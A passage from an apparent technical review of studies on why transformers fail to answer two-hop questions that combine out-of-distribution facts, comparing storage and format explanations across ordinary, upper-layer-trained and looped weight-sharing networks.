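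Success on OOD-ID questions is hard to reconcile with a general rule of this kind, since the first fact in such a question was never a first hop in training. Ye and colleagues call this success illusory, a side effect of shared hidden states. In their account, an atomic question and the start of a two-hop question share the state at r1, so training on ID facts brings the state that a second hop can use close to the one that outputs the bridge entity. The OOD states then drift into the same cluster. On this reading, the network never learns to apply an isolated fact as a first hop, but because of this clustering it happens to produce a state that the upper layers can use.

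The explanation is well supported, but "illusory" is a strong word for the result. A network that identifies Barack's wife from a fact it has seen only in isolation and then looks up her employer has done everything the question requires. It does this on questions it has not trained on, so it is generalizing, although Ye and colleagues have shown that this ability depends on the mix of training data, which makes it fragile.

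The exposure account also has to draw on the network's internal workings to explain why the two hops differ. A rule about roles in the training data does not explain why the first hop is exempt. It is exempt because of the order in which a transformer reads, which gives the first hop a state in common with the atomic question but gives the second hop none.

### The coverage principle

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) generalize the exposure view in *The Coverage Principle* and define exactly what a training set supports. They consider inputs of a fixed length, such as three tokens, and ask when a learner may replace one fragment of an input with another.

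Two fragments are functionally k-equivalent if the training set contains at least k pairs of inputs that differ only in which of the two fragments they contain, and the two inputs in every such pair have the same answer. An input is in the k-coverage of the training set if a series of swaps between k-equivalent fragments can turn a training example into it. According to the coverage principle, if a learner generalizes only by exploiting such equivalences, the training data do not constrain its answers to inputs outside the coverage.

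For example, if "Barack, wife, employer" and "Craig, sister, employer" are both in the training set with the same answer, then "Barack, wife" and "Craig, sister" are 1-equivalent, provided no other pair contradicts this. A training example for "Craig, sister, home town" then brings "Barack, wife, home town" into the coverage. But if no two-hop example uses Michelle's birth year as its second hop, swapping one route to Michelle for another never produces a training example with the answer. The coverage principle therefore leads to the same conclusion as the ablation by Ye and colleagues.

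Chang and colleagues tested the principle on an 8-layer network with questions of the form

t = f2(f1(x1, x2), x3)

where f1 and f2 are two separate random tables over 50 tokens. They allowed 70% of the entries in each table to appear in training. With 5,000 training examples, every ID test question was already within the 1-coverage, but a single shared context was not enough for efficient learning. In a run with 10,000 examples, the network learned questions with more evidence of equivalence much faster, while those with little evidence improved late even over 50,000 passes through the data. This agrees with what Ye and colleagues found about the frequency of second hops. Accuracy on questions that needed an unseen table entry stayed at the chance level of 1 in 50.

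That last figure is weaker evidence about isolated facts than it seems, because Chang and colleagues did not train on atomic facts. A question with an unseen entry therefore depends on random information that cannot be inferred from the training examples, so no learner could beat chance on it. Ye and colleagues ran a fairer test, because their network had trained on the missing fact many times as an atomic question.

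Chang and colleagues provide evidence on the role of network size. They measured how many examples a network needed to answer nearly all new ID questions, and found that this number grew as the number of tokens raised to a power of about 2.1 to 2.3. The exponent barely changed between networks of 68 million and 1.5 billion weights. Larger networks evidently still needed examples that show which fragments are interchangeable.

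### Whether exposure is a rival to storage

Wang and colleagues had already written that the upper layers store only the atomic facts "that appear as the second hop" in training. The exposure account has the same condition but doesn't refer to layers. For an ordinary transformer trained on atomic facts and two-hop examples in the usual format, a fact has the exposure it needs exactly when the storage account predicts a copy of it in the upper layers. The two accounts therefore make the same predictions about the mixed questions, the ablation, the effect of frequency and the three-hop results, so these experiments can't be used to choose between them.

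Applying the coverage principle to the 2024 task shows that the exposure account leaves something unexplained. The principle is defined for inputs of a single length, so it cannot link the two-token question "Michelle, born in" to the three-token question "Barack, wife, born in". If we allow fragments of different lengths, "Barack, wife" and "Michelle" are equivalent, because "Barack, wife, employer" has the same answer as "Michelle, employer". At φ = 7.2, the training set contains about seven such pairs of questions for each ID first hop. A learner that used them would replace "Barack, wife" with "Michelle" and answer the ID-OOD question from the atomic fact.

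The training data contain everything needed to work out the answer, including ample evidence that the two fragments mean the same thing. The network fails to use this evidence, so a lack of examples cannot be the whole explanation. A possible reason, according to the storage account, is that different layers look up the birth year in the two questions.

The accounts make different predictions when researchers change the network but not the data. Wang and colleagues reported that sharing weights between lower and upper layers allowed their network to answer OOD questions, which should not happen if exposure in the second-hop role is strictly necessary. Chang and colleagues likewise list reusing one operation in several positions as a way to generalize beyond coverage. Zhang and colleagues got OOD second hops to work by training the upper layers on the isolated facts, and Venuto and Venuto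 did so by also presenting atomic facts at the second-hop position. Neither group added two-hop examples that contained the OOD facts. The exposure account is therefore false as a strict rule about two-hop examples, but it still accurately describes what an ordinary transformer learns from the usual training set.

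## Training the missing facts into the upper layers

If OOD second hops fail because the upper layers hold no copy of the fact, adding a copy there should make them work. Zhang and colleagues tried this on a network and graph the same size as those in the 2024 experiment. They first measured what the unmodified upper layers do with an isolated fact.

They first trained the network in the ordinary way for 3.5 million steps. At 4,096 examples per step, that is about 45,000 passes through the training set, compared with about 3,300 in Wang and colleagues' longest run. By the end, the network answered new ID-ID questions almost perfectly and got more than 80% of OOD-ID questions right, but its accuracy on ID-OOD and OOD-OOD questions was still close to zero. If Michelle's birth year was an OOD fact, the network had seen it about 45,000 times as an atomic question by then.

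### What the upper layers do with an isolated fact

In the atomic question "Michelle, born in", the network has to produce 1964 from the position of "born in". To see how much of the work remains after a given layer ℓ, Zhang and colleagues compared the hidden state at that position, h(ℓ), with the state at the same position after the last layer, h(8). They looked for a single matrix W that turns one into the other for all atomic facts:

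h(8) ≈ W h(ℓ)

They fitted W on some of the facts and tested it on the rest, measuring the squared error and cosine similarity between the predicted and actual states. Because the graph is random, the fitted facts carry no information about the others. If W still predicts the final state for a fact it wasn't fitted on, the answer must already be present in h(ℓ), and the remaining layers only change its form.

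Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) applied a similar method to pretrained language models in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* They fitted a linear map from the embedding of a question's subject to the embedding of the final answer. The better the map fitted a task, such as finding the birth year of a film's director, the fewer signs they found that the model computed the intermediate answer.

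For atomic questions, Zhang and colleagues found an almost perfect fit from layer 5 onwards. After that layer, the state at "born in" already represents 1964. For two-hop questions, they measured the state at r2. The fit there was much worse at layer 5 and improved gradually over the next three layers, where the second hop takes place.

They then blocked attention in three neighbouring layers at a time. In atomic questions, they stopped the position of "born in" from attending to "Michelle". In two-hop questions such as "Barack, wife, born in", they stopped it from attending to "wife".

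| Layers with blocked attention | Atomic questions | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower layers | large loss of accuracy | almost no effect |
| Layers 6 to 8 | minor effect | accuracy close to zero |

So for an atomic question, the network retrieves Michelle's birth year in the lower layers and no longer needs her name from layer 6 on. For a two-hop question, it needs the information about her in those upper layers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on atomic facts teaches the upper layers to map a finished answer to the output, but not to "reason" from an entity and a relation to the answer.

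The linear fit supports this less strongly than it seems to. In a two-hop question, the state at r2 after layer 5 represents only the relation, because the bridge entity is still at the position of r1. No function of the relation alone, linear or not, could give Barack's wife's birth year. The poor fit therefore shows that the state at r2 still lacks information from another position. The blocking experiment shows this more directly. The poor fit is not evidence that the upper layers carry out an especially complicated operation.

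Another limitation is that 95% of the atomic facts are ID facts. The upper layers can look up nearly all of these, since they do so whenever an ID fact is the second hop. Yet when the same facts come up in atomic questions, these layers just pass on the answer. The two measurements describe what the upper layers do once the answer has reached them, and those layers could also hold a copy of the fact.

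The measurements do fill a gap in the original argument. Wang and colleagues had inferred that training on an atomic question does not cause the upper layers to store the fact, since the lower layers can answer it. The blocking experiment confirms that the upper layers contribute almost nothing to the lookup.

This need not be true of every transformer. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) trained networks on biographies of invented people and fitted a separate readout at each layer to see at which layer an attribute, such as a person's employer, became readable. In ordinary networks of 11 layers, the amount of readable information reached half its final value at 65% of the depth with 20,000 people, and at 92% with 100,000. Those networks had learned only single facts, so nothing in their training rewarded early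 retrieval. In the two-hop network, ID facts have to be ready by about layer 5 to serve as first hops, which may be why the lower layers come to handle atomic facts in general. The two-hop network also has far fewer facts to store for its size.

### How the intervention works

Zhang and colleagues gave the upper layers the practice that atomic questions do not provide. They started from the network that had trained for 3.5 million steps, because by then the states that represent an entity are much the same whichever first hop produced them. They then repeated the following procedure:

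1. Continue ordinary training for a while, so that the network does not lose its existing abilities.
2. Run two-hop training examples through the network and save states after layer 5: one at r1 for each entity, and one at r2 for each relation.
3. For each OOD fact, put together the saved states of its subject and its relation.
4. Feed the pair into layer 6 and train layers 6 to 8 to output the object of the fact.

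For Michelle's birth year, the entity state might come from "Barack, wife, employer" and the relation state from "Alice, son, born in". Layer 6 receives both states as if the lower layers had just produced them, and training adjusts the upper layers until they output 1964. No two-hop example contains an OOD fact.

After 7,750 steps of this continued training, accuracy on both ID-OOD and OOD-OOD questions had risen substantially. Zhang and colleagues show the rise as a curve but do not state a final accuracy in the text. The 7,750 steps were only about 0.2% of the length of the ordinary training, which had produced almost no improvement on these questions.

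The extra training covers 2,000 facts. About 40,000 possible two-hop questions use one of these facts as the second hop, and Zhang and colleagues tested about 5,000 of them. Each fact has to work for about 20 possible questions, one for every route to its subject, which a network that had only memorized more two-hop answers could not achieve. The intervention seems to have added a fact that the network can use whenever the first hop leads to Michelle.

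Some of these questions require the network to generalize further than others. The state at "wife" is the same in "Barack, wife, employer" and "Barack, wife, born in". If Zhang and colleagues saved this state for Michelle, the upper layers have already trained on almost exactly the pair of states that they will receive in the test question. For the other routes to Michelle, success depends on her states being interchangeable.

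There is good evidence that a network's state for an entity in one fact can stand in for its state for the same entity in another. Zhang and colleagues replaced the bridge entity's state in two-hop questions with one from a different atomic fact about the same entity. The network usually still gave the right answer once it had learned the corresponding type of question. Massoli and colleagues ran this kind of test on ten-hop chains in a looped transformer. Even when they replaced the whole state at the relevant position, the network kept its original answer in more than 98% of cases.

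OOD-OOD questions are a harder test because the saved states come from two-hop training examples, whose first hops are all ID. To answer an OOD-OOD question, the network must apply the newly trained lookup to a state that an OOD fact produced. The gain on these questions is evidence against the version of the format account in which such states are unusable, at least in a network trained for this long.

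### Using token embeddings instead

In two further experiments, Zhang and colleagues fed ordinary token embeddings into the upper half of the network to imitate the effect of sharing weights between the two halves, which also makes OOD second hops work.

In the first of these experiments, they added a step after each pass through the ordinary training set. They fed the embeddings of "Michelle" and "born in" into layer 5, skipping the lower half, and trained layers 5 to 8 to output 1964. They did this for all atomic facts, both ID and OOD. The second row of the table gives the results.

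| Training | ID-OOD | OOD-ID | OOD-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | almost 0% | over 80% | almost 0% |
| Ordinary, plus atomic facts fed into layer 5 | nearly 100% | about 6% | about 4% |
| Two-hop examples, plus atomic facts for each half separately | high | 25% | 15% |

The score of nearly 100% on ID-OOD questions is in one respect better evidence than the main intervention, because the upper layers learned Michelle's birth year from her embedding, not from the states they would receive in a test question. The network could still use the year after working out that Barack's wife is Michelle.

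This works only if the lower half produces a representation of Michelle that is close enough to her embedding. Zhang and colleagues believe that the added training forces this alignment. The ID facts probably play a large part. The upper half now has to retrieve her employer both in two-hop examples and in the added atomic training, and a single stored copy can serve both purposes only if her representation is similar each time. Once it is, the same layers can also retrieve her birth year. Venuto and Venuto observed a similar dependence on ID facts with a different method. When they presented OOD facts at the position of the second hop but left out ID facts in the same format, OOD accuracy did not improve.

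However, the added training badly damaged performance on OOD-ID questions, where accuracy reached only about 6%. This also explains the poor result on OOD-OOD questions. If the second hop almost always works and an OOD first hop works 6% of the time, the network should answer about 6% of OOD-OOD questions, which is close to the 4% Zhang and colleagues observed. The upper layers now had the facts they needed, but the first hop rarely produced the bridge entity in a form they could use.

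Zhang and colleagues attribute the damage to interference between two ways of training on the same facts. In an ordinary atomic question, the lower half can look up the fact, and the upper half can simply pass on the answer. When the embeddings go straight into layer 5, the upper half has to do the lookup. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this conflict prevents the states produced by OOD first hops from joining the clusters whose formation Ye and colleagues linked to success on OOD-ID questions.

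To test this explanation, the researchers removed the atomic facts from the ordinary training set and kept only the two-hop examples. They then trained the lower four and upper four layers separately on all atomic facts, starting from token embeddings each time. Accuracy rose to 25% on OOD-ID questions and 15% on OOD-OOD questions, about four times as high as before, and remained high on ID-OOD questions. The change supports their explanation, although OOD-ID accuracy was still far below what ordinary training achieves.

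The storage account suggests another possible reason for the damage, which Zhang and colleagues do not discuss. Once the upper half holds every atomic fact, it can answer an atomic question as long as the lower half passes it the two tokens. Training then puts little pressure on the lower half to store OOD facts, because they never serve as first hops in training. These facts would then be missing from the lower half instead of the upper. Training the lower half separately prevents this, because it must then answer every atomic question alone, which would also explain the fourfold improvement.

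It would not explain why 75% of OOD-ID questions still fail. A likely cause is that the lower half only has to produce a state from which the output step can decode "Michelle". For ID facts, the two-hop examples also shape this state so that the upper half can use it, but nothing does this directly for OOD facts. If that is right, a network can have both a storage problem and a format problem, and one may become visible only after the other is solved.

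### A missing skill or a missing fact

Zhang and colleagues write that the failure "does not stem from missing knowledge" but from a mismatch between what the upper layers learn to do and what two-hop questions require. This explanation is hard to tell apart from the storage account, even though it sounds like a rival to it.

The upper layers carry out the second hop of new ID-ID questions almost perfectly, so they have the general skill, but they cannot get from Michelle and "born in" to 1964.

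In a random graph, that step requires only retrieving the fact, so saying that the upper layers have not learned to reason from this pair to 1964 amounts to saying that they lack this fact in a usable form. Zhang and colleagues are right that the network as a whole has the knowledge, but this is consistent with the storage account, in which the knowledge is missing just from the layers that need it.

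The two views differ on whether practice with some facts should help with others. If the network lacks a skill, it should learn that skill from enough examples and then apply it to other facts. Ordinary training already tests this, and the upper layers' practice with ID facts does not carry over to OOD facts. A more direct test would apply the intervention to half of the OOD facts and measure accuracy on the other half, but Zhang and colleagues trained on all of them. Venuto and Venuto came close to this test by presenting only some OOD facts at the second-hop position. In their smaller graph, this restored only part of the OOD accuracy, as expected if each fact has to be added separately.

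A general skill of using hidden states as input should need about the same number of weights however many facts there are, whereas second copies of the facts need more weights with every fact. The capacity estimates of Johnston and colleagues pointed to two copies, so they favour missing facts over a missing skill. Johnston and colleagues also trained networks on chosen pairs of a middle person and an attribute only as one-hop questions, never as the second hop of a two-hop question. The networks failed on two-hop questions that needed these pairs.

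They tried to confirm this picture by looking inside the networks, but could not. They trained linear probes to recover the middle person from the hidden states, and these did barely better than probes for an arbitrary other relation of the first person. The results also did not clearly distinguish networks that had learned to combine facts from those that had memorized answers. In their data, the evidence from hidden states does not match the evidence from capacity, although it does in the 8-layer network.

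He et al.'s description of grokking fits the storage account better than it fits their own explanation, a representational mismatch. They found that a network follows the same reasoning path on in-distribution questions before and after grokking, and concluded that grokking gradually integrates memorized facts into this existing path. But the transformers they studied share weights between layers, so integrating a fact cannot mean storing a second copy of it in a higher layer. Their conclusion also conflicts with Wang et al.'s finding that the second hop forms during grokking.

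One result from Zhang and colleagues suggests that the boundary between the two halves is less sharp than the storage account implies. They found that pairs of entities whose facts lead to more of the same objects have more similar average states at layer 5. Michelle's state after layer 5 may therefore carry some information about the objects her facts lead to, as well as who she is. If so, the lower layers already contain part of the information required for the second hop. However, the finding is only a correlation, and very few pairs of entities in a random graph have many objects in common.

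### What the repair leaves open

The intervention shows that the lower layers already provide the information needed for an OOD second hop. The upper layers can use this information and have the capacity to store the missing facts. They mishandle particular entity-relation pairs, and correcting this in the upper layers is enough to improve accuracy on complete two-hop questions.

The repair is much weaker evidence about the cause of the defect, because it trains almost exactly the step that was missing. Layers 6 to 8 receive the states for Michelle and "born in", give the wrong answer, and are trained on the right one. Most explanations of the original failure would predict an improvement from this. If the upper layers had already held a copy of her birth year that her state at r1 could not retrieve, the extra training would have created a new link from that state to 1964, and the accuracy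 curve would have looked the same. The repair therefore shows that adding a usable copy is sufficient, but not that the upper layers held no copy before.

Lack of space probably doesn't explain the gap. The eight layers have about 57 million weights. Picking one object out of 2,000 takes about 11 bits, so second copies of all the OOD facts would add only about 22,000 bits. That is negligible even if the layers can store well under the 2 bits per weight that Johnston and colleagues took as the limit.

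Wang and colleagues' explanation, that the upper layers lack an incentive to learn the facts, is more plausible. When these layers only pass on a finished answer to an atomic question, the training error is already close to zero, so they learn almost nothing about Michelle.

Zhang and Chen found that being able to copy an answer can have this effect, although they studied a looped transformer. Their model, Baton-Q, runs the same four layers twice. Between the two passes, it stores the entity predicted so far in an extra slot, as a token embedding. In a two-hop question, the second pass can read the bridge entity from this slot. In an atomic question, the slot already contains the final answer, so the second pass can copy it instead of looking it up.

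When Zhang and Chen trained this model to predict only the answers, its accuracy on OOD questions peaked at an average of 85% but fell to 29% by the end of training. They then hid the slot that contained the answer in atomic questions, changing nothing else, and the average final accuracy was 80%. Three of the four runs ended between 88% and 95%, while the fourth still declined to 44%. Zhang and Chen's explanation is that an atomic question answered by copying no longer trains the lookup that the second hop relies on.

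The comparison with an ordinary transformer is imperfect, because Baton-Q at first learned to answer OOD questions and then lost much of that ability, whereas the 8-layer network never acquires it, and because Zhang and Chen split their data by entity. The idea that still applies is that training can repeat a fact thousands of times without strengthening every part of the network that might later need it, if another part can already supply the answer.

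Johnston and colleagues saw a different case of training neglecting facts that would have been useful. They gave each person only four relations and four other properties, and trained on ten two-hop questions for every one-hop question. Under these conditions, learning one two-hop answer reduced the total error 2.5 times as much as learning one single fact. Small networks filled their capacity with two-hop answers and hardly learned the single facts, although storing and combining the facts would have given better results overall. Training favored what reduced the error immediately, and in ordinary training, storing a second copy of an OOD fact brings no immediate reduction.

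If the upper layers lack OOD facts because ordinary training never requires those facts there, then the copies that Zhang and colleagues added should fade once the extra training stops. Weight decay would keep shrinking the weights that hold them, and no ordinary example would strengthen those weights again. Zhang and colleagues alternated the two kinds of training throughout and do not report a run in which the extra training ended, so their results do not test this prediction.

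## Sharing weights between lower and upper layers

If the lower and upper layers use the same weights, one copy of a fact is enough for both hops. Training on "Michelle, born in" then puts her birth year in layers that run again during the second hop. The storage account therefore predicts that an OOD fact will work as a second hop in such a network, even though no two-hop training example contains it.

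A looped transformer shares weights by running a stack of layers, for example four, and then running the same layers again on their output. For "Barack, wife, born in", the first loop should find Michelle at the position of "wife", and the second should apply the same lookup to Michelle and "born in". Together, the loops would compute f(f(Barack, wife), born in), where f is the reusable function described earlier.

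### Looped networks on a single graph

Wang and colleagues tied layers 1 to 4 of their network to layers 5 to 8 and trained it at φ = 12.6. Accuracy on OOD-OOD questions, which had stayed at zero in all their ordinary networks, began to rise, though much more slowly than on ID-ID questions.

Zhang and colleagues tied the same layers at φ = 7.2 and tested all four types of question. They also tried a newer network design, in the style of Meta's Llama models, and a dataset of sentences based on real facts from the online database Wikidata. The table gives accuracy in percent.

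| Network and data | ID-ID | OOD-ID | ID-OOD | OOD-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, random graph | 100 | 97 | 97 | 84 |
| Llama style, random graph | 100 | 99 | 83 | 54 |
| GPT-2 style, Wikidata | 100 | 98 | 79 | 66 |
| Llama style, Wikidata | 99 | 98 | 74 | 62 |

Real facts are easier to guess than random ones. To limit guessing, Zhang and colleagues capped each answer at 20% of the questions with the same pair of relations. Guessing from the relations therefore can't explain the Wikidata scores.

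The OOD-OOD scores are lower than the scores on mixed questions suggest. If OOD first hops and OOD second hops failed independently, the first network should get about 0.97 × 0.97, or 94%, of OOD-OOD questions right, and the second about 82%. They got 84% and 54%. The storage account doesn't explain this shortfall, since both facts are in the shared layers, but the format account does. In an ID-OOD question, the bridge state comes from a first hop that the network was trained on in two-hop examples. In an OOD-ID question, the network was trained on the same second lookup from other states for the same entity. An OOD-OOD question has neither a first hop nor a second lookup trained in this way.

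The exact scores are uncertain because, in an appendix, Zhang and colleagues put the shared-weight network at about 80% on OOD-ID questions and 60% on OOD-OOD questions, well below the scores in the table. A 4-layer version, which ran two layers twice, was unstable and reached only about 10% on OOD-OOD questions, while 16- and 24-layer versions did better than the 8-layer one.

Kohli and colleagues provide the best control for the amount of computation. They trained a stack of four layers on the same kind of graph, also at φ = 7.2, and ran it one, two, four or eight times. With one loop, the network failed on OOD-OOD questions, and with two or more it learned to answer them. Looping also gave the network more steps to compute an answer, so they trained an ordinary network of eight separate layers, which performs as much computation as four layers run twice. This network had twice as many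 layer weights as the looped ones but never answered OOD-OOD questions, so neither too little computation nor too little capacity can explain its failure.

They give another possible reason why ordinary networks fail. In their 8-layer network, the bridge entity of an OOD-OOD question became readable only from about layer 7, which may be too late for a second lookup. This can't be the main cause, because ordinary networks also fail on ID-OOD questions, where the first hop is an ID fact and finishes in time.

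### Why OOD accuracy comes so late

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the looped network's OOD accuracy lagged far behind its ID accuracy. In Kohli and colleagues' experiment, OOD accuracy rose only after ID accuracy was nearly perfect. If separate storage were the only obstacle, a looped network should answer OOD questions almost as soon as it has learned to answer ID ones, because by then it can combine facts, and every fact is in the layers that carry out the second hop.

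He and colleagues trained a weight-sharing network that fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, it came to recover the right bridge entity for OOD questions consistently, but its answers to those questions became reliable only after 1 million steps. Most of the delay therefore came when the network had the bridge entity and the second fact but could not yet combine them.

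The network of Kohli and colleagues converged faster on OOD questions when it used more loops. It needed about 7,000 epochs, or complete runs through the training data, with two loops and about 2,000 with four. The four-loop version also took fewer hours to train. Both versions store their facts in the same four layers, and two lookups need only two loops, so something other than storage must have limited the slower version. The network may use the additional loops to convert the bridge state into a form that the lookup can read, although Kohli and colleagues did not test this.

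### Sharing weights also changes the format

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the bridge entity enters the second loop in the same form as an ordinary input token. They compared the two-hop question "Barack, wife, born in" with the atomic question that matches its second hop, "Michelle, born in". The table gives the average cosine similarities.

| Comparison | Ordinary network | Looped network |
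|---|---|---|
| State at "wife" after layer 4, embedding of "Michelle" | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| State at "wife" after layer 5, state at "Michelle" after layer 1 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| Two-hop state at "born in" after layer 4, its embedding | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Two-hop state at "born in" after layer 5, atomic state after layer 1 | 0.31 | 0.85 |

In the looped network, layer 5 reuses the weights of layer 1. After layer 5, the representation of the two-hop question is much like that of the atomic question at the start, so the remaining layers can process it in the same way. The two are less similar when the second loop begins, before layer 5 runs, and at that point the similarity for the relation is even weaker than in the ordinary network. The first shared layer evidently helps make the two representations similar.

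The zero for the ordinary network is expected, because its layers 1 and 5 have separate weights and nothing in training pushes their outputs to point in the same directions.

Michelle's token and her bridge state probably match because one stored copy of an ID fact can work for both only if they are similar. The same explanation applied when Zhang and colleagues fed token embeddings into layer 5 of an ordinary network. Weight decay also favors a match, because a separate link for each form would mean storing the fact twice in the same layers. OOD facts can be used as second hops only once the two forms match, which would explain why OOD accuracy rises so late.

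Sharing weights in a looped network makes the fact available to the second hop and also pushes the bridge entity towards the form in which the network learned the fact. The looped network's success therefore supports the storage account but does not show that storage was the only problem. The upper-layer training that Zhang and colleagues tried earlier has a similar limitation, because it supplied the missing facts in exactly the form in which the bridge entity arrives.

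### A network that has the facts and still fails

Sharing weights makes little difference when OOD questions come from a separate graph. Fu and colleagues trained a looped transformer with two loops for 3,000 epochs on their pair of graphs, where φ is 2 and no OOD entity serves as a bridge in training. They read its predictions after each loop.

| Type of question | Correct after loop 1 | Correct after loop 2 |
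|---|---|---|
| Atomic facts, both graphs | 100% | 100% |
| Two-hop training examples | 8.8% | 100% |
| New ID-ID questions | 0.9% | 71.1% |
| OOD-OOD questions | 0.0% | 8.3% |

The network answers fewer than one in ten OOD questions, even though it can recall every fact in a single loop, which gives the second loop access to all of them. It also finds the bridge entity in the first loop, after which the logit lens assigns the correct entity a probability of almost 1 for both ID and OOD questions. It gets few two-hop questions right until the second loop, so it isn't relying on answers memorized in the first.

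Fu and colleagues traced the failure to the form of the bridge state. The state's cosine similarity to the bridge entity's embedding was only 0.33 for ID questions and 0.27 for OOD questions. As in the earlier calculation, the lens can decode the entity even though the state points mostly in other directions.

To test whether this matters, they changed the state at the position of r1 between the two loops:

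new state = (1 − α) × old state + α × normalized embedding of b*

Here b* is the token the network ranks highest at that position, and α sets how much of b*'s embedding to mix in. At α = 0.1, OOD accuracy rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. At about α = 0.5, ID and OOD accuracy both came close to 100%.

This is the clearest evidence for the format account. Fu and colleagues changed no weights, so they cannot have added a fact or a new link to one. They also didn't supply the entity, since b* was the network's own top prediction. The lookup must therefore already have worked for the bridge entity's embedding and failed for the state that the first loop produced. Zhang and colleagues could not show this by training the upper layers, because the training itself might have created the link.

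The cosines, 0.33 and 0.27, are too close to explain by themselves why ID questions went so much better than OOD ones. Training on two-hop examples probably accounts for much of the gap. On average, an entity in the first graph is the bridge in 20 of these examples, which teach the second loop to read the entity's imperfect state. The second loop gets no such training for entities in the second graph. Fu and colleagues make the related point that nothing in training directly pushes the bridge states of OOD entities towards their embeddings.

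Fu and colleagues then built the blending into a new architecture called DiscoLoop. Between loops, it adds a weighted average of all token embeddings to the hidden state at each position, where each token's weight is the probability the network gives it at that position. When nearly all the probability is on Michelle, this average is close to the Michelle embedding. They report accuracy close to 100% on both ID and OOD questions. In a three-hop version with two bridge entities, DiscoLoop reached about 65% on OOD questions, while a plain looped transformer stayed near zero.

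### Three conditions for using an isolated fact

Zhang and Chen had even less success with a plain looped transformer. They turned the facts from the same two graphs into short sentences, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Barack's wife's employer is" followed by the answer. Over 3,000 epochs, OOD accuracy never exceeded 1.2% in a looped transformer, an ordinary 8-layer transformer or DiscoLoop, whether they trained the networks on the answers alone or on every token.

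Their own Baton models, including Baton-Q, are looped transformers that pass the bridge entity to the second loop in an extra slot. The slot holds an average of token embeddings like the one in DiscoLoop, so for Michelle it contains something close to her ordinary embedding. Zhang and Chen propose three conditions under which a network can use isolated facts in this way:

1. Both hops run the computation that answers atomic questions.
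2. The bridge entity enters the second hop as its token embedding.
3. The position that gives the answer cannot read a decoded version of the answer it computed in the first loop.

Separate storage violates the first condition because an ordinary transformer must perform the second hop with different weights. The second condition corresponds to the format account. The third condition rules out copying, which can prevent the lookup from being trained even when the facts and the format are right.

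For each condition, Zhang and Chen took one Baton model and changed only the feature being tested. The results are OOD accuracies averaged over four runs. "Peak" is the highest accuracy during training, and "final" is the accuracy at the end.

| Condition | Change | Peak before and after | Final before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, restored | Stop training the bridge position to predict r2 | 0% → 93% | 0% → 6% |
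| 2, broken | Pass on a hidden state instead of an embedding | 100% → 2% | 99% → 2% |
| 3, restored | Hide the slot that holds the finished answer | 85% → 98% | 29% → 80% |

Zhang and Chen tested the first condition with Baton-H, a version in which the ordinary state just after "Barack's wife's" has to supply the bridge entity. When they trained on every token, they also trained this state to predict the next word, "employer". It could not easily predict both Michelle and "employer", and the model failed even on most ID questions. Removing that one training target raised final ID accuracy from 3% to 100% and let the model answer OOD questions for a time.

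For the second condition, Zhang and Chen used Baton-Q₀, in which a separate helper state finds the bridge entity. No prediction target applies to this state, so training does not push it towards "employer". They rescaled the helper state to the length of an embedding and wrote it directly into the slot, without decoding it first. OOD accuracy fell to almost zero, although the helper state still identified the right bridge entity in at least 99.9% of OOD questions. ID accuracy remained at 92%. This experiment is the reverse of the blending experiment, and Zhang and Chen predicted its outcome before running it. Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that format is what limits looped networks on this pair of graphs.

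The network in the second test had all of training to learn to read the hidden state, and it learned to do so for ID entities. The skill did not carry over to entities that had never been bridges. So a network that can read one entity's bridge state may be unable to read another's.

The third test is the Baton-Q test described earlier, in which the model could copy the answers to atomic questions. Zhang and Chen believe that copying also makes DiscoLoop fail. In their 32 runs, DiscoLoop memorized the two-hop training answers in the first loop and repeated them in the second. When they replaced the decoded answer between the loops with a wrong entity, the model gave that entity as its final answer to every ID and OOD question. Replacing the decoded bridge entity had almost no effect.

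They then switched off DiscoLoop's added embedding only at the answer position. In the symbolic format that Fu and colleagues used, two runs reached 97% and 100% on OOD questions. This confirms that a decoded bridge entity helps, but doesn't explain why Fu and colleagues succeeded without the change. Their paper doesn't give the network's size or all its training settings, and one of these may have prevented the copying.

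### The decline under next-token training

Most two-hop studies train a network only on the final answer, whereas language models learn to predict every token. Zhang and Chen found that this difference matters even for a model that meets all three conditions. When trained on answers alone, Baton-Q₀ ended with an average accuracy of 99% on OOD questions. When trained on every token, it peaked at 78% and ended at 49%, with the six runs ending between 14% and 86%.

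At the end, the model still answered every atomic question about the second graph correctly, so it had not forgotten the facts. In nearly all runs, it also still put the right bridge entity in the slot for at least 86% of OOD questions. Writing the correct embedding into the slot by hand raised OOD accuracy by at most 18 percentage points. The loss of accuracy therefore arose mainly in the second hop, even though that hop had the right input and shared its weights with the atomic lookup.

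Part of next-token training consists of predicting things that the context does not determine. After "Barack's wife's", the next word could be any of Michelle's ten relations, but the training set happens to contain only about two of them after that phrase. Zhang and Chen wondered whether learning such accidents caused the decline, so they split the error signal at each token into three parts:

q − e = (q − p_ref) + (p_ref − p_train) + (p_train − e)

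Here q is the model's probabilities for the next token, and e assigns probability 1 to the token that follows. p_train contains the frequencies in the training set, while p_ref treats all entities alike and gives each of Michelle's ten relations a probability of 10%. The middle term rewards the model for learning which questions the training set includes. The last term is the noise from seeing one example at a time.

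Replacing the actual next tokens with the frequencies in p_train removed the noise and raised the average final OOD accuracy from 49% to 73%. Using p_ref instead also removed the middle term, but the final accuracy was only 58%. The decline therefore does not depend on memorizing chance patterns in the training set.

The prediction target that mattered most was the second relation, such as "employer" after "Barack's wife's". When Zhang and Chen removed this target from the p_ref version, final OOD accuracy returned to 99%. Adding only this target to answer-only training lowered accuracy to 37%. Removing it from ordinary next-token training helped less, and accuracy ended at 61%, so other targets also lower accuracy somewhat. Changing the weight decay, the learning rate schedule or another optimizer setting did not prevent the decline.

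How this target damages the second hop is unknown. Using the same weights does not guarantee the same computation, because what a layer does also depends on its input. The answer comes after "is" in both kinds of sentence, but more words precede it in a two-hop sentence. The model may learn to treat the two cases differently, and OOD entities appear only in atomic sentences during training. If so, a fact can become unusable in the second hop even though the weights that store it are available and the bridge entity arrives in the right form.

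### Adding new facts to a weight-sharing network

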